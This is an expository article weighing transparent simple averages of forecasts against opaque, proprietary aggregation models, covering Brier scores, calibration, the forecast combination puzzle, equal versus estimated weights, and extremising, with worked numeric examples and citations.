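# Should opaque forecasting models be trusted over transparent simple averages?

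## Simple averages, opaque models and how forecasts are scored

Forecast aggregation combines several forecasts of the same thing into one. The simplest method is to take their mean. More elaborate statistical models weight and adjust each forecaster's predictions, and some companies keep the workings of such models secret. Researchers have argued for decades about how much accuracy the elaborate methods add and whether anyone should rely on a number they cannot check.

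Suppose a buyer wants to know how likely regulators are to approve a drug this year. A vendor has collected probabilities from forty forecasters and offers two estimates based on them. The vendor's secret algorithm gives 72%. The median, which the buyer could work out from the list in a minute, is 60%. The buyer has to decide whether the 12-point difference comes from real information or from a flaw in the algorithm.

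Metaculus, an online platform where volunteers forecast public events, used to present its users with much the same choice. Its *FAQ* describes both options. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction, which the platform retired in November 2024, came from a model that weighted and adjusted each user's forecasts.

The same document has an example with three forecasters, who put an event at 80%, 60% and 20%. A simple average gives every forecast the same weight, which yields 53%. The median is the middle forecast, 60%. It differs from the simple average mainly in how it treats outliers. If the lowest forecast drops from 20% to 1%, the average falls to 47% and the median stays at 60%. A weighted average gives some forecasters more weight than others. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the original three forecasts give 62%. The weights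 usually come from past accuracy, and estimating them adds error.

Any of these can serve as a baseline, the simple forecast that a complex model must beat to justify its use. So can the base rate, which is how often events of that kind have happened before. In *Some simple forecasting methods*, a section of their textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos write that a new method that fails to beat such benchmarks is "not worth considering".

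### Secrecy and complexity

A transparent model is one whose inputs and calculation a user can see and repeat. An opaque model is one that users cannot inspect. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) distinguishes two reasons for this: the model may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner may keep it proprietary.

Secrecy and complexity can occur separately. A vendor might simply average its five best forecasters and refuse to name them, which makes the formula secret but very simple. Rudin thinks the same is true of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. A large neural network whose developer has released every parameter is open but complicated. Anyone can run it, but nobody can follow by eye how billions of numbers produce a forecast of 72%. Many commercial machine-learning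 models are both secret and complicated. Rudin gives the example of a proprietary air-quality model from BreezoMeter, which Google used during the 2018 California wildfires. It rated the air as good when several other models rated it as dangerous, and outsiders had no way to find out why.

Publishing a model ends its secrecy but doesn't make it less complicated. With an open but complicated model, an outsider at least knows which variables go in and can try invented cases to see how the answer changes. With a secret model, the outsider may not be able to run a single case, however short the formula is. Rudin also notes that rivals can reconstruct a very short formula from its outputs, so a firm that makes money from a secret formula has a reason to make it complicated.

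Whether a method is simple also depends on who uses it. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, define a simple method as one that its users understand, however many variables it has, and they propose testing this by asking the users to explain it. Armstrong had once run a similar test at a large firm that had paid a high price for a model of how advertising affected its market share. His team interviewed several of the firm's analysts, and none could explain how the model worked, even though the vendor had run courses on the method.

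### The Brier score

A buyer who cannot see inside a forecast can still score it once the outcomes are known. The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ the probability for question i and oᵢ its outcome. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Suppose the buyer tries the vendor's two products on three questions:

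| Question | Outcome | Algorithm | Squared gap | Median | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| B | 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | | | 0.18 | | 0.13 |

The median scores better, but only because of question B. If that event had happened, the algorithm would have scored 0.05 and the median would still have scored 0.13. Three questions are far too few to choose between two forecasters, and even a much longer record can leave it unclear which of two similar forecasters is better.

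The Brier score is named after a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scale ran from 0 to 2 and his figures are double the modern ones for the same forecasts. His example used ten real rain forecasts, which score 0.095 on today's scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so forecasting 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.21. The comparison shows that the forecaster could tell wet periods from dry ones, which the 0.095 alone would not show.

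Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome achieves this. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% and says so expects a penalty of 0.21. If she rounds up to 100%, she expects 0.30, because three times in ten it will stay dry and she will get the full penalty of 1. If the gap were not squared, she would expect a penalty of 0.42 for the honest forecast and 0.30 for the exaggerated one, so she would do better by exaggerating. Statisticians call a score that rewards honest probabilities "proper".

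### Calibration and out-of-sample tests

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, then of all the events she puts at 70%, about 70% occur. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, gives an example with 64 forecasts that take only five values. Of the 12 events with a forecast of 75%, 9 happened, exactly as they should. Of the 8 with a forecast of 0%, 2 happened, which is a bad miss for a forecast that claims certainty. The overall Brier score is 0.199, and it splits into three parts:

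Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty = 0.012 − 0.061 + 0.249

Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration, so lower is better. Resolution is the credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same set. It is largest when about half the events happen, and in Kolassa's example it is by far the largest of the three. Comparing two vendors' Brier scores is therefore of little use if they answered different questions, since 0.10 on easy questions can be worse than 0.20 on hard ones. Good calibration alone is also little reason to choose a forecaster, because one who gives the true base rate every time has perfect calibration but no resolution.

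Accuracy scores mean little if they are calculated on the data used to build the model, because a flexible model can fit past outcomes closely by picking up accidents that will not recur. An out-of-sample test therefore uses only outcomes that were not used to build or tune the model. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, another section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, treats performance on new data as the only way to determine accuracy. Forecasters commonly divide the data, fit the model on one portion and score it on the other. In *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong (2001) warns against choosing a time-series model by how well it fits the data used to build it, and adds that forecasters often break such rules, even in academic studies.

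Secrecy makes the problem worse because the buyer cannot see which outcomes the vendor used to tune the algorithm. A vendor who tries fifty versions on the same test data and reports the best one has in effect tuned the algorithm on that data. The cleanest evidence is a series of dated forecasts that the vendor published before anyone knew the outcomes.

A related fault is leakage, in which a model has access to information about the outcome it is meant to forecast. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o and two other language models, all now several generations old, on 568 Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025. All three models were correct with more than 95% confidence on 27% of the questions, which Spiro set aside as probably leaked from the training data. Without those questions, GPT-4o's Brier score worsened from 0.183 to 0.242. The filter also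 removes questions that were easy, so leakage may not explain all of the change. The human forecasters' score worsened too, from 0.084 to 0.100.

### Why averaging works, and where it stops

If the event happens, the three earlier forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20% have squared errors of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.64, with a mean of 0.28. The simple average of the forecasts has a squared error of 0.22. The squared error of an average always equals the mean squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts, so the average never does worse than that mean and does better whenever the members disagree. It can easily do worse than the best member, whose error here is 0.04. The median is not guaranteed to match or beat the members' mean squared error, though here its error of 0.16 is lower than the average's.

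How much averaging gains over many questions depends on whether the forecasters make the same mistakes. Let there be n unbiased forecasts, each with error variance s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of the average's error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

With s² = 1, r = 0.3 and n = 10 this comes to 0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37. Ten forecasters thus reduce the error variance to 37% of one forecaster's, where ten with independent errors would have reduced it to 10%. More forecasters shrink only the second term, and the first is a floor:

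| Forecasts averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.77 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) make the same point in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, where they equate a set of dependent sources to a smaller number of independent ones. For n forecasters whose errors all have the same correlation r with one another, Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives that smaller number as n/[1 + (n − 1)r]. Ten forecasters at r = 0.3 are therefore worth about 2.7 independent ones, and adding more forecasters at that correlation can never raise the number above about 3.3.

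The last column of the table uses 0.77, the average correlation that Spiro found between the errors of the three language models. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds. The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because errors on yes-or-no questions depend partly on chance in the outcome, which affects all forecasters. Two forecasters who both say 70% will miss by the same amount whether or not the event happens, even if 70% was exactly right. Newer models may not be more independent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that the errors of different language models correlate more strongly as the models become more capable.

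All this assumes unbiased forecasts. If every forecaster overstates the quantity by the same amount b, the average also overstates it by b, and its mean squared error is b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/n]. Spiro's three models all leaned towards "yes", by 0.118, 0.071 and 0.140, so their average does too, by 0.110. Adding forecasters with the same bias would reduce the variance of the combined forecast but not its bias. Metaculus, explaining why crowds do well, likewise says that individual biases tend to balance out provided the whole group is not biased in the same way.

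*Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, a 2017 paper on the "inefficiency of central tendency", proves that a weighted average of differing forecasts is not calibrated even when each forecast is. This is one reason some aggregators extremise, or push the combined probability away from 50%.

People who have studied choices like the buyer's disagree. Some think the simple average should be the default, and that a more complicated method should replace it only if it is shown to forecast better. This view draws on Clemen (1989), a review that urged practitioners to make combining forecasts routine, and on Green and Armstrong's case for simple methods. A second view is that a good out-of-sample record is enough reason to trust a model, whether or not anyone outside the company can see how it works. A third view is that opaque models should not be used for decisions about people, such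 as bail or credit. Rudin proposes a somewhat narrower rule for certain high-stakes decisions, which would prohibit deploying a black box where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

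## The case for the simple average

People who want the simple average as the default argue that forecasters have to estimate the best weights from past errors, and that mistakes in those estimates usually reduce accuracy more than the better weights would improve it. They seldom claim that equal weights are the best possible. Green and Armstrong add a reason that does not depend on accuracy, which is that users who can follow a method can also catch mistakes, missing variables and fraud.

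### From airline forecasts to a puzzle

*The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline traffic. One set came from exponential smoothing, which projects an average of past values with more weight on recent ones. The other came from a Box-Jenkins model, which estimates how each month's value depends on the months before it. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reproduces the monthly errors for 1953. The two sets had mean squared errors of 196 and 188. Their simple average had a mean squared error of 150, which is 20% lower than that of the better set.

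Most of the gain from averaging came from a few months. In July one forecast was 24 too high and the other 10 too low, so their average missed by only 7. July alone accounts for more than half of the gap between the average's score of 150 and the two forecasts' mean score of 192. In March both forecasts were too low, by 18 and 24, so averaging them could not help much.

Bates and Granger also derived weights from each method's past errors. In theory such weights should do at least as well as equal ones, but researchers who tried them repeatedly found that they did worse. Twenty years later Clemen (1989), in *Combining forecasts*, listed more than 200 works on the subject and wrote that in many studies the average had "performed best or almost best". The organisers of a forecasting competition on 1,001 economic time series tried two ways of combining forecasts, and the simple average did better.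 Clemen also cites a 1974 study by Newbold and Granger in which weights that allowed for correlations between the forecasts' errors performed poorly. He left open why the average works so well and under what conditions other methods work better.

Clemen meant his paper as a catalogue, not a critical review, so it doesn't count the results for and against the simple average. Some of the studies it lists favor other methods. In one, a Bayesian weighting of professional economists' forecasts beat both their average and their median. Winkler and Makridakis (1983), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, tested five ways of estimating weights and found that two of them beat the simple average. Later authors have nevertheless cited that study as early evidence for the average.

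In *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*, Stock and Watson (2004) made separate forecasts from individual predictors, using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. These forecasts were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they did worse than a benchmark that used only past output growth. Combinations of them often beat the benchmark, and the most successful combinations, like the mean, reacted least to recent performance. Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle. Liu and Vasnev quote a definition of the puzzle as the "repeated finding that simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods".

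It is a puzzle because an optimiser can choose equal weights, so the optimal weights can never do worse than the simple average on the data used to fit them.

### What the best weights are worth

Take two unbiased forecasts whose errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance c. If the first gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the error variance of the combination is

V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)c

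The earlier formula for the variance of a simple average is the special case of equal weights and equal variances. Setting the slope of V to zero gives the best weight on the first forecast:

w* = (σ₂² − c) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c)

Suppose the better of two forecasters has an error variance of 1, the other has an error variance of 1.44, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The covariance is then 0.5 × 1 × 1.2 = 0.6, and the best weight on the better forecaster is 0.84/1.24, or 0.68. Combining the forecasts with that weight gives an error variance of 0.871, while equal weights give 0.910. Compared with using the better forecaster alone, the simple average therefore achieves about 70% of the improvement that the best weights would bring, without requiring any knowledge of who is better.

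Someone who has only past outcomes to go on will not hit 0.68 exactly. The cost of missing it is the square of the miss times 1.24, which is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts:

V(w) = 0.871 + 1.24(w − 0.68)²

Estimating w from n past outcomes is a regression with one unknown slope, so by standard regression theory the variance of the estimate is about 0.871/(1.24n). Multiplying that by 1.24 gives the expected increase in error from estimating w, about 0.871/n. Perfect weights would reduce error by 0.039, so estimated weights are expected to do better than the simple average only once 0.871/n falls below 0.039, which takes about 22 outcomes.

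| Past outcomes | Standard error of the weight | Error variance, estimated weight | Error variance, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.958 | 0.910 |
| 22 | 0.18 | 0.911 | 0.910 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.893 | 0.910 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.880 | 0.910 |

Estimating the weight breaks even with the simple average when the standard error of the estimate equals the best weight's distance from one half, which is 0.18 here. If the best weight were 0.55, the standard error would have to be below 0.05 to beat the simple average, and even a perfect estimate would bring only a tiny gain.

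For quarterly economic forecasts, 22 outcomes take five and a half years to collect. Forecasts made several periods ahead add a further delay because, as *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) points out, their errors become known only when those periods have passed. The calculation also assumes that the two forecasters' accuracy and the correlation between them never change. If they do, old outcomes become misleading, and discarding them leaves fewer to estimate from.

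More forecasters mean more weights to estimate. In the most favourable case, according to *Combining Forecasts* (Elliott and Liao, 2025), estimating the weights for k forecasts from n past outcomes increases the expected error variance by (k − 1)/n times its optimal value. If ten forecasters offered the same proportional gain as the two in the example, it would take about 200 outcomes, or fifty years of quarterly data, for the gain to offset this added error.

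### Why estimated weights disappoint

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, ran simulations and reexamined one of Stock and Watson's studies. They concluded that error in estimating the weights explains the puzzle. They also supported the old advice to ignore covariances, which means weighting each forecast by the inverse of its own mean squared error. In the example, this gives the better forecaster a weight of 1.44/2.44, or 0.59. The combined forecast then has an error variance of 0.880, which is three quarters of the way from the equal-weights figure to the optimum.

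Weights of this kind are also steadier. On a large-sample approximation, the estimate of 0.59 has about a quarter of the variance of the estimate of 0.68, and it does better than equal weights after seven or eight outcomes. The approximation is rough for so few outcomes, but it suggests that this method is a serious rival to the simple average. The method is also nearly as easy to check, because a user needs only the forecasters' past errors to repeat the whole calculation.

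Covariances cause trouble because the best weights depend strongly on them. If the correlation in the example rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the best weight on the better forecaster rises from 0.68 to 1.29, and the weight on the other falls to −0.29. A higher forecast from the weaker forecaster then lowers the combined forecast. This can be right if the correlation really is 0.9, but a short record may not be enough to distinguish 0.9 from 0.7.

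Bates and Granger derived their formula as if the weights were fixed numbers. In *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016), Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues redid the derivation with random weights, because people estimate weights from noisy data. The combination can then be biased even if every forecast in it is unbiased. With two forecasts, the bias equals the covariance between the estimated weight and the gap between the forecasts. If a forecaster tends to get a high weight when her forecast is higher than her colleague's, the combination is biased upwards. Random weights also generally increase the variance. The "optimal" combination is therefore not guaranteed to beat equal weights or even the individual forecasts.

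Some statisticians think this explanation gives too much importance to the weights. *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* (2022) reports that, to a first approximation in large samples, estimating the weights adds neither bias nor variability. Sample size partly reconciles the two results. The variance curve is flat near its minimum, so the variance added by a misjudged weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while most sampling noise shrinks only as 1/√n. This added variance is negligible in a very long record, but with 20 outcomes it is as large as the gain from weighting.

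In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) attribute the puzzle to the way researchers usually produce combinations, which leaves tests of relative accuracy with little power to detect a real difference. They think more efficient estimation, where feasible, would remove the problem. Suppose someone in the example knew the exact weight of 0.68 and wanted to prove from a track record that it beats 0.5. With normally distributed errors, the average difference in squared error would reach twice its standard error only after about 365 outcomes. A test on 40 outcomes would usually find no significant difference, and a researcher might then report that nothing beats the average.

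The average can win by equally trivial margins. Smith and Wallis, as quoted by Claeskens and colleagues, concluded that the puzzle in one of Stock and Watson's examples rested on a gain "that has no practical significance". Many published comparisons therefore support only the claim that nobody has shown the weighted method to be better. This is enough to justify using the average as the default, but not to show that it is the most accurate method available.

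### Dropping forecasts and averaging the rest

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights would have gained little over the simple average. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, states this condition, and Elliott and Liao set out to measure how large the gains can be. They used real GDP forecasts from 1968 to 2019 from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists. They formed all 6,648 possible groups of three forecasters who had more than 40 forecast quarters in common. The simple average beat estimated optimal weights out of sample in about half of the groups. Many of the groups share members, so this is much less evidence than 6,648 separate trials would be.

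The survey also shows why optimal weights can improve so little on equal ones. The forecasters had similar error variances, and their errors were all positively correlated, mostly strongly. Elliott and Liao drew random correlation matrices with equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights. For most of these matrices, using the optimal weights, even if they were known perfectly, reduced the expected squared error by less than about 5%. With seven forecasts, estimating the weights was expected to add more error than the optimal weights could remove for nearly all the matrices when there were 100 past outcomes, and for 90% of them when there were 200.

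Elliott and Liao then worked out which correlations would make averaging look worst under these restrictions. In that case, some forecasters make independent errors and the rest are near-copies of one another. The best weights are zero for the near-copies and equal for everyone else, which is still a simple average, but of fewer forecasters. They therefore proposed searching all subsets of forecasters and averaging the forecasts in the subset with the best past record. The table shows the average out-of-sample squared error in some of their simulations, with weights estimated from 100 outcomes. An error of 1 is unavoidable because part of the outcome is unpredictable.

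| Simulated forecasters | Average of all | Estimated optimal weights | Average of best past subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, of whom six are near-copies | 1.735 | 1.614 | 1.530 |
| Eight, of whom one is redundant | 1.156 | 1.230 | 1.214 |
| Eight, random correlations, no negative optimal weights | 1.407 | 1.490 | 1.448 |
| Seven, random correlations, negative optimal weights possible | 1.469 | 1.398 | 1.465 |

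Dropping forecasts produces a large gain in the first row, where most of the forecasts are redundant. In the next two rows, searching for the best subset does harm because, with 100 outcomes, the search often picks a subset that was just lucky. In the last row, where the best weights may be negative, ordinary regression does best, so the other rows support averaging only to the extent that their simulated forecasters resemble real ones.

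Equal weights are optimal exactly when each forecaster's error has the same covariance with the error of the average, which means that every row of the table of error variances and covariances has the same sum. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) turn this condition into a diagnostic in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*. Many patterns of correlation satisfy the condition, and the forecasters need not be equally accurate.

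Feng and colleagues applied the idea to forecasts of the return on US shares over Treasury bills, made from 13 economic and financial predictors. For forecasts one month ahead, the best mixture of equal and optimised weights was close to equal. Equal weights alone still had a negative out-of-sample R², which here means that they did worse than the historical mean, an even simpler baseline. At 12 and 24 months ahead, versions of the optimised weights did best.

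That possibility is central to the objections Qian, Rolling and colleagues raise in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). They accept that estimation error matters but dispute that the average is robust. In one of their cases, the first forecaster uses the correct model and the second forecasts only the historical mean. If the predictable part of the outcome varies as much as the noise, the average of the two has, in the long run, a mean squared error 25% higher than the first forecaster's. Combining cannot improve on the correct model here, so the sensible aim is to identify the forecaster who uses it. This is also easier than learning the best weights. The error added by having to find the best single forecaster grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, while the error added by having to find the best weights grows roughly in proportion to that number.

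Published studies seldom contain such bad forecasters. Researchers usually screen the candidate models first, and professional economists discard their own failures before they answer a survey. Qian and colleagues think this screening explains part of the average's success. They think publication bias explains some of it too, since few authors dwell on the cases where the average does badly. The choice of forecasters may therefore matter more to a buyer than the choice of weights. If a vendor reports a simple average without disclosing how it picked the panel, the buyer can't check the part of the method that most needs checking.

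### Equal weights for predictors

Psychologists reached a similar conclusion about a different problem, predicting an outcome from several facts about a case. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, called a linear model "proper" if its weights are chosen to fit the data as well as possible and "improper" otherwise. An admissions office that wants to predict students' grades might use test scores, school marks and references. An improper model could put these on the same scale, give each a plus or minus sign according to whether it should raise or lower the prediction, and add them up. Dawes argued that such models predict surprisingly well because people are good at choosing the relevant variables and knowing whether each raises or lowers the outcome, even though they are bad at combining them in their heads.

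The exact weights often make little difference when predictors are correlated. Suppose two standardised predictors have a correlation of 0.5. A score that counts the first one double has a correlation of 0.98 with a score that counts both equally, so the two scores will rank people in nearly the same order. Estimating the weights by regression can therefore add little accuracy, and in a small sample the estimates can reflect a lot of noise. Clemen credits Einhorn and Hogarth with a 1975 theory that explains why equal weights work well for both predictors and forecasts.

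Green and Armstrong describe Graefe's test of equal weights on nine established models for forecasting US presidential elections. Replacing the models' regression weights with equal weights reduced out-of-sample error by 5% on average. Equal weights also let Graefe combine all 27 of the models' variables in a single index, which a regression could hardly do with so few past elections. The index had 48% less error than the typical model and 29% less than the best one. Most of that gain plausibly comes from the additional information rather than the weighting.

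In a test on petrol prices, however, equal weights did worse overall than a regression. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Is there a Golden Rule?*, forecast the monthly US price of unleaded petrol from its own past value, the oil price, new housing starts and unemployment. They fitted both models on 24, 60 or 108 months of data and tested them on the following two years. The regression's advantage was larger with more data and at longer horizons. The two models were comparable only with 24 months of data, where equal weights were marginally better up to six months ahead and 5.9% worse at seven to twelve months.

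These results are consistent with the break-even calculation. Last month's petrol price predicts this month's far better than housing starts do, so equal weights discard a lot of useful information, and a few years of data are enough to detect the difference. Fildes and Petropoulos cite earlier advice to prefer equal weights until there are 100 observations per predictor, but in their data regression already did better with 15.

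### Economic surveys and COVID-19

Genre and colleagues (2013), in *Combining Expert Forecasts*, used the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters to test whether any method could beat the simple average for growth, unemployment and inflation in the euro area. The methods they tried included weights based on past performance and statistically optimal weights. Some gave promising results, especially for inflation. But Qian and colleagues report that the improvement over the simple average became unclear once the data included a period of financial crisis. Genre and colleagues also warned that when researchers test many methods against one benchmark, a few will beat it by luck.

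Estimated weights are hard to rely on in a crisis, because the forecasters who did best in calm years may have been the ones who assumed that calm would continue. The COVID-19 pandemic was a more severe case of this problem. Ray and colleagues (2023) compared ways of combining the case and death forecasts that many research teams had submitted to a common US hub. "Trained" ensembles gave more weight to teams with better recent records, and "untrained" ones treated all teams alike. The teams' relative accuracy shifted over time, and some occasionally submitted forecasts far out of line with the reported figures. Ray and colleagues judged the equally weighted median a good choice for public health officials under these conditions, but added that trained ensembles can also help where some teams have consistently done well.

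They recommended the median, which is less sensitive than the mean to an occasional wild forecast. The result supports treating forecasters equally, but it does not show that the mean is always the right way to do so.

Forecasters can also improve on the average without changing its weights. Liu and Vasnev noticed that the errors of Bates and Granger's airline combination tended to persist from one month to the next. Adding half of last month's error to the new forecast reduced the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a larger gain than combining had brought. In the US survey of economists, the same correction often improved the mean forecast one quarter ahead, but the benefit largely disappeared at four quarters. In a simulation where the errors stopped persisting halfway through, the correction increased the later mean squared error by about 11%. It can't be used for one-off questions, which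 have no previous error to add, but where it does apply, anyone can reproduce it with a pocket calculator.

### Green and Armstrong's review and its critics

The broadest evidence for simplicity is Green and Armstrong's review in the *Journal of Business Research*. They found 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods in 32 papers, and in 81 of them the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate. In the 25 papers with usable figures, complexity raised the forecast error by 27% on average. Armstrong went further in Wharton Magazine, writing that "violations of Occam's razor have all been harmful". But the complex method did better in the review's other 16 comparisons, although no paper favoured complexity on balance.

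Most of this evidence concerns other questions than how to combine forecasts:

| Type of method | Papers | Comparisons | Simple better or similar | Average rise in error from complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 4 | 4 | 4 | 28.2% |
| Extrapolation from past values | 17 | 62 | 51 | 27.5% |
| Causal models | 8 | 23 | 19 | 25.3% |
| Combining forecasts | 3 | 8 | 7 | 23.9% |

The figure of 23.9% for combining comes from only four estimates. One of the studies, on forecasts of school revenues, found that a complex way of combining them raised the error from 5.5% to 10.7%, an increase of 94%. If that is one of the four estimates and all four count equally, it contributes 23.5 of the 23.9 points, and the other three together contribute almost nothing. The remaining evidence is less dramatic. In 15 experiments, 264 people estimated 311 quantities, and a trimmed mean, which leaves out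 the most extreme answers, was more accurate than 13 complex alternatives. For economic and election forecasts, the simple average beat a Bayesian method in five comparisons and lost in one. These results are decent support for using the average by default, but they do not show that elaborate weighting typically raises forecast error by a quarter.

Green and Armstrong define "simple" by what users understand, which also affects the count. Any average of forecasts is simple by this definition, however many methods produced the forecasts, and so are seasonal adjustment, damped trends and a 27-variable election index. Brighton and Gigerenzer, who contributed to the same issue, did not accept that combining forecasts is simple. A reader who takes "simple" to mean having few parts would classify some of the 97 comparisons differently.

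Green and Armstrong looked for studies by searching the internet, following up references and writing to authors, and say they tried especially hard to find cases where complexity helped. Of the 27 authors whose email addresses they had, 21 replied, and one team disputed how the review had treated its results on neural networks. A late appeal for contrary evidence added little. Most of the suggested studies equated complexity with the number of variables, which the review's definition of complexity excludes, so it may have kept out some successes of larger models. Green and Armstrong used their own judgement to decide which methods were complex, and published their ratings. They described their estimates as crude and did not claim to have found every relevant study.

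Some of the comparisons are also between groups of methods. In the first of three large forecasting competitions, the simplest suitable methods averaged 34% less error than the complex ones, and no complex method was more accurate than they were. By the third, the advantage had shrunk to nearly 1%. Green and Armstrong think contestants had learned by then to enter methods close to the simple ones. A buyer who can look up which of 17 complex methods has the best record learns little from their average error.

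In the same issue, Fildes and Petropoulos responded to a companion paper in which Armstrong, Green and Graefe had proposed a "Golden Rule" of conservative forecasting. Their commentary was not aimed at the review of 97 comparisons, but it tests the same general preference. They compared standard methods on the later part of each of 998 monthly series from the third competition. Exponential smoothing with seasonal adjustment and a damped trend did best overall. ARIMA, the family of models that Box and Jenkins developed, came second in almost every category. On series where the ranking of methods had been stable, ARIMA did about 35% better than simpler methods such as basic exponential smoothing.

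Both sides can claim this result. Fildes and Petropoulos say the winner partly breaks the conservative rule because it allows for both trend and seasons, but Green and Armstrong count damping and seasonal adjustment as simple. The strong showing of ARIMA is harder to reconcile with the case for simplicity. Fildes and Petropoulos also selected the 224 series on which ARIMA had been most accurate in an earlier validation period, and it continued to perform very well on them afterwards, about as well as the damped method. A good record can therefore be a reason to trust a method even when the method is complicated.

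Green and Armstrong acknowledge that a study by Fildes and Petropoulos supports unequal weights when there is prior evidence about which methods forecast best under the conditions at hand. To explain why buyers keep paying for complexity without such evidence, they cite an experiment by Eriksson in which 200 people with postgraduate degrees read abstracts of research papers. One abstract had an added sentence containing an irrelevant equation, and overall the readers judged it to be of higher quality with the nonsense mathematics. Green and Armstrong conclude that sellers of complex methods bear the burden of proof. Fildes and Petropoulos reject any automatic preference for simple methods, but they too advise forecasters to evaluate every method against a simple benchmark.

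## The case for complex and proprietary models

Defenders of complex models can accept that sellers bear the burden of proof, because they think a good out-of-sample record meets it. A buyer with several hundred scored forecasts has direct evidence of the model's accuracy. Seeing the model's formula would give her weaker evidence, because many sensible-looking formulas forecast badly.

A simple average is also less transparent than it looks. The buyer in the drug example can recalculate the average, but she cannot inspect how the forty people arrived at their numbers. If she trusts their unexplained judgements because such groups have forecast well before, she already accepts a good track record as a reason for trust.

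The more practical complaint is that averaging discards information. It gives a forecaster with years of good results the same weight as a newcomer, and it treats three people who have read the same report like three who have each found something different. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues compared many ways of combining probabilities from geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Simple averaging improved accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise, the random scatter in people's judgements. More complex methods, such as Bayesian aggregators and prediction markets (where people trade contracts on an event), also reduced bias and extracted more of what the forecasters knew.

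### Extremising step by step

Suppose three forecasters all start from a 50% chance that regulators will approve a drug. Each then finds a piece of evidence that the others have not seen and moves to 70%. The simple average and the median are both 70%. But someone who had seen all three pieces of evidence would be more confident than any of them.

When three forecasters each move from 50% to 70% on different evidence, their combined probability can be calculated using odds. A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 70% means odds of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, so each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by 2.33. If the pieces are independent given the outcome, their effects multiply, and the combined odds are 2.33³, or 12.7, which is a probability of 93%. If all three forecasters had read the same report, its evidence would count only once and 70% would be right.

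Most groups fall somewhere between these cases. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so an aggregator can average the forecasters' log-odds and multiply the result by a factor a:

combined log-odds = a × mean log-odds

In this example, the mean log-odds are 0.847. Multiplying them by a = 1 leaves the forecast at 70%, and multiplying them by a = 3 raises it to 93%, the value under full independence. With a = √3, about 1.73, the log-odds become 1.47 and the forecast is 81%.

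The √3 comes from Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* They looked for the rule with the best worst-case performance when the aggregator doesn't know how the experts' information overlaps. Their rule extremises the average, which means moving it away from the prior, the expected value before any expert has seen evidence. With three experts, the simple average guarantees at least 52% of the improvement on the prior that complete information would bring. Extremising raises the guarantee to about 60%, and no method that ignores the prior can guarantee more than 56%. The best factor depends on the number of experts and approaches √3 only as that number grows. Neyman and Roughgarden also studied estimates of quantities such as GDP growth, not log-odds, so the 81% is a rough compromise rather than the optimum for three people.

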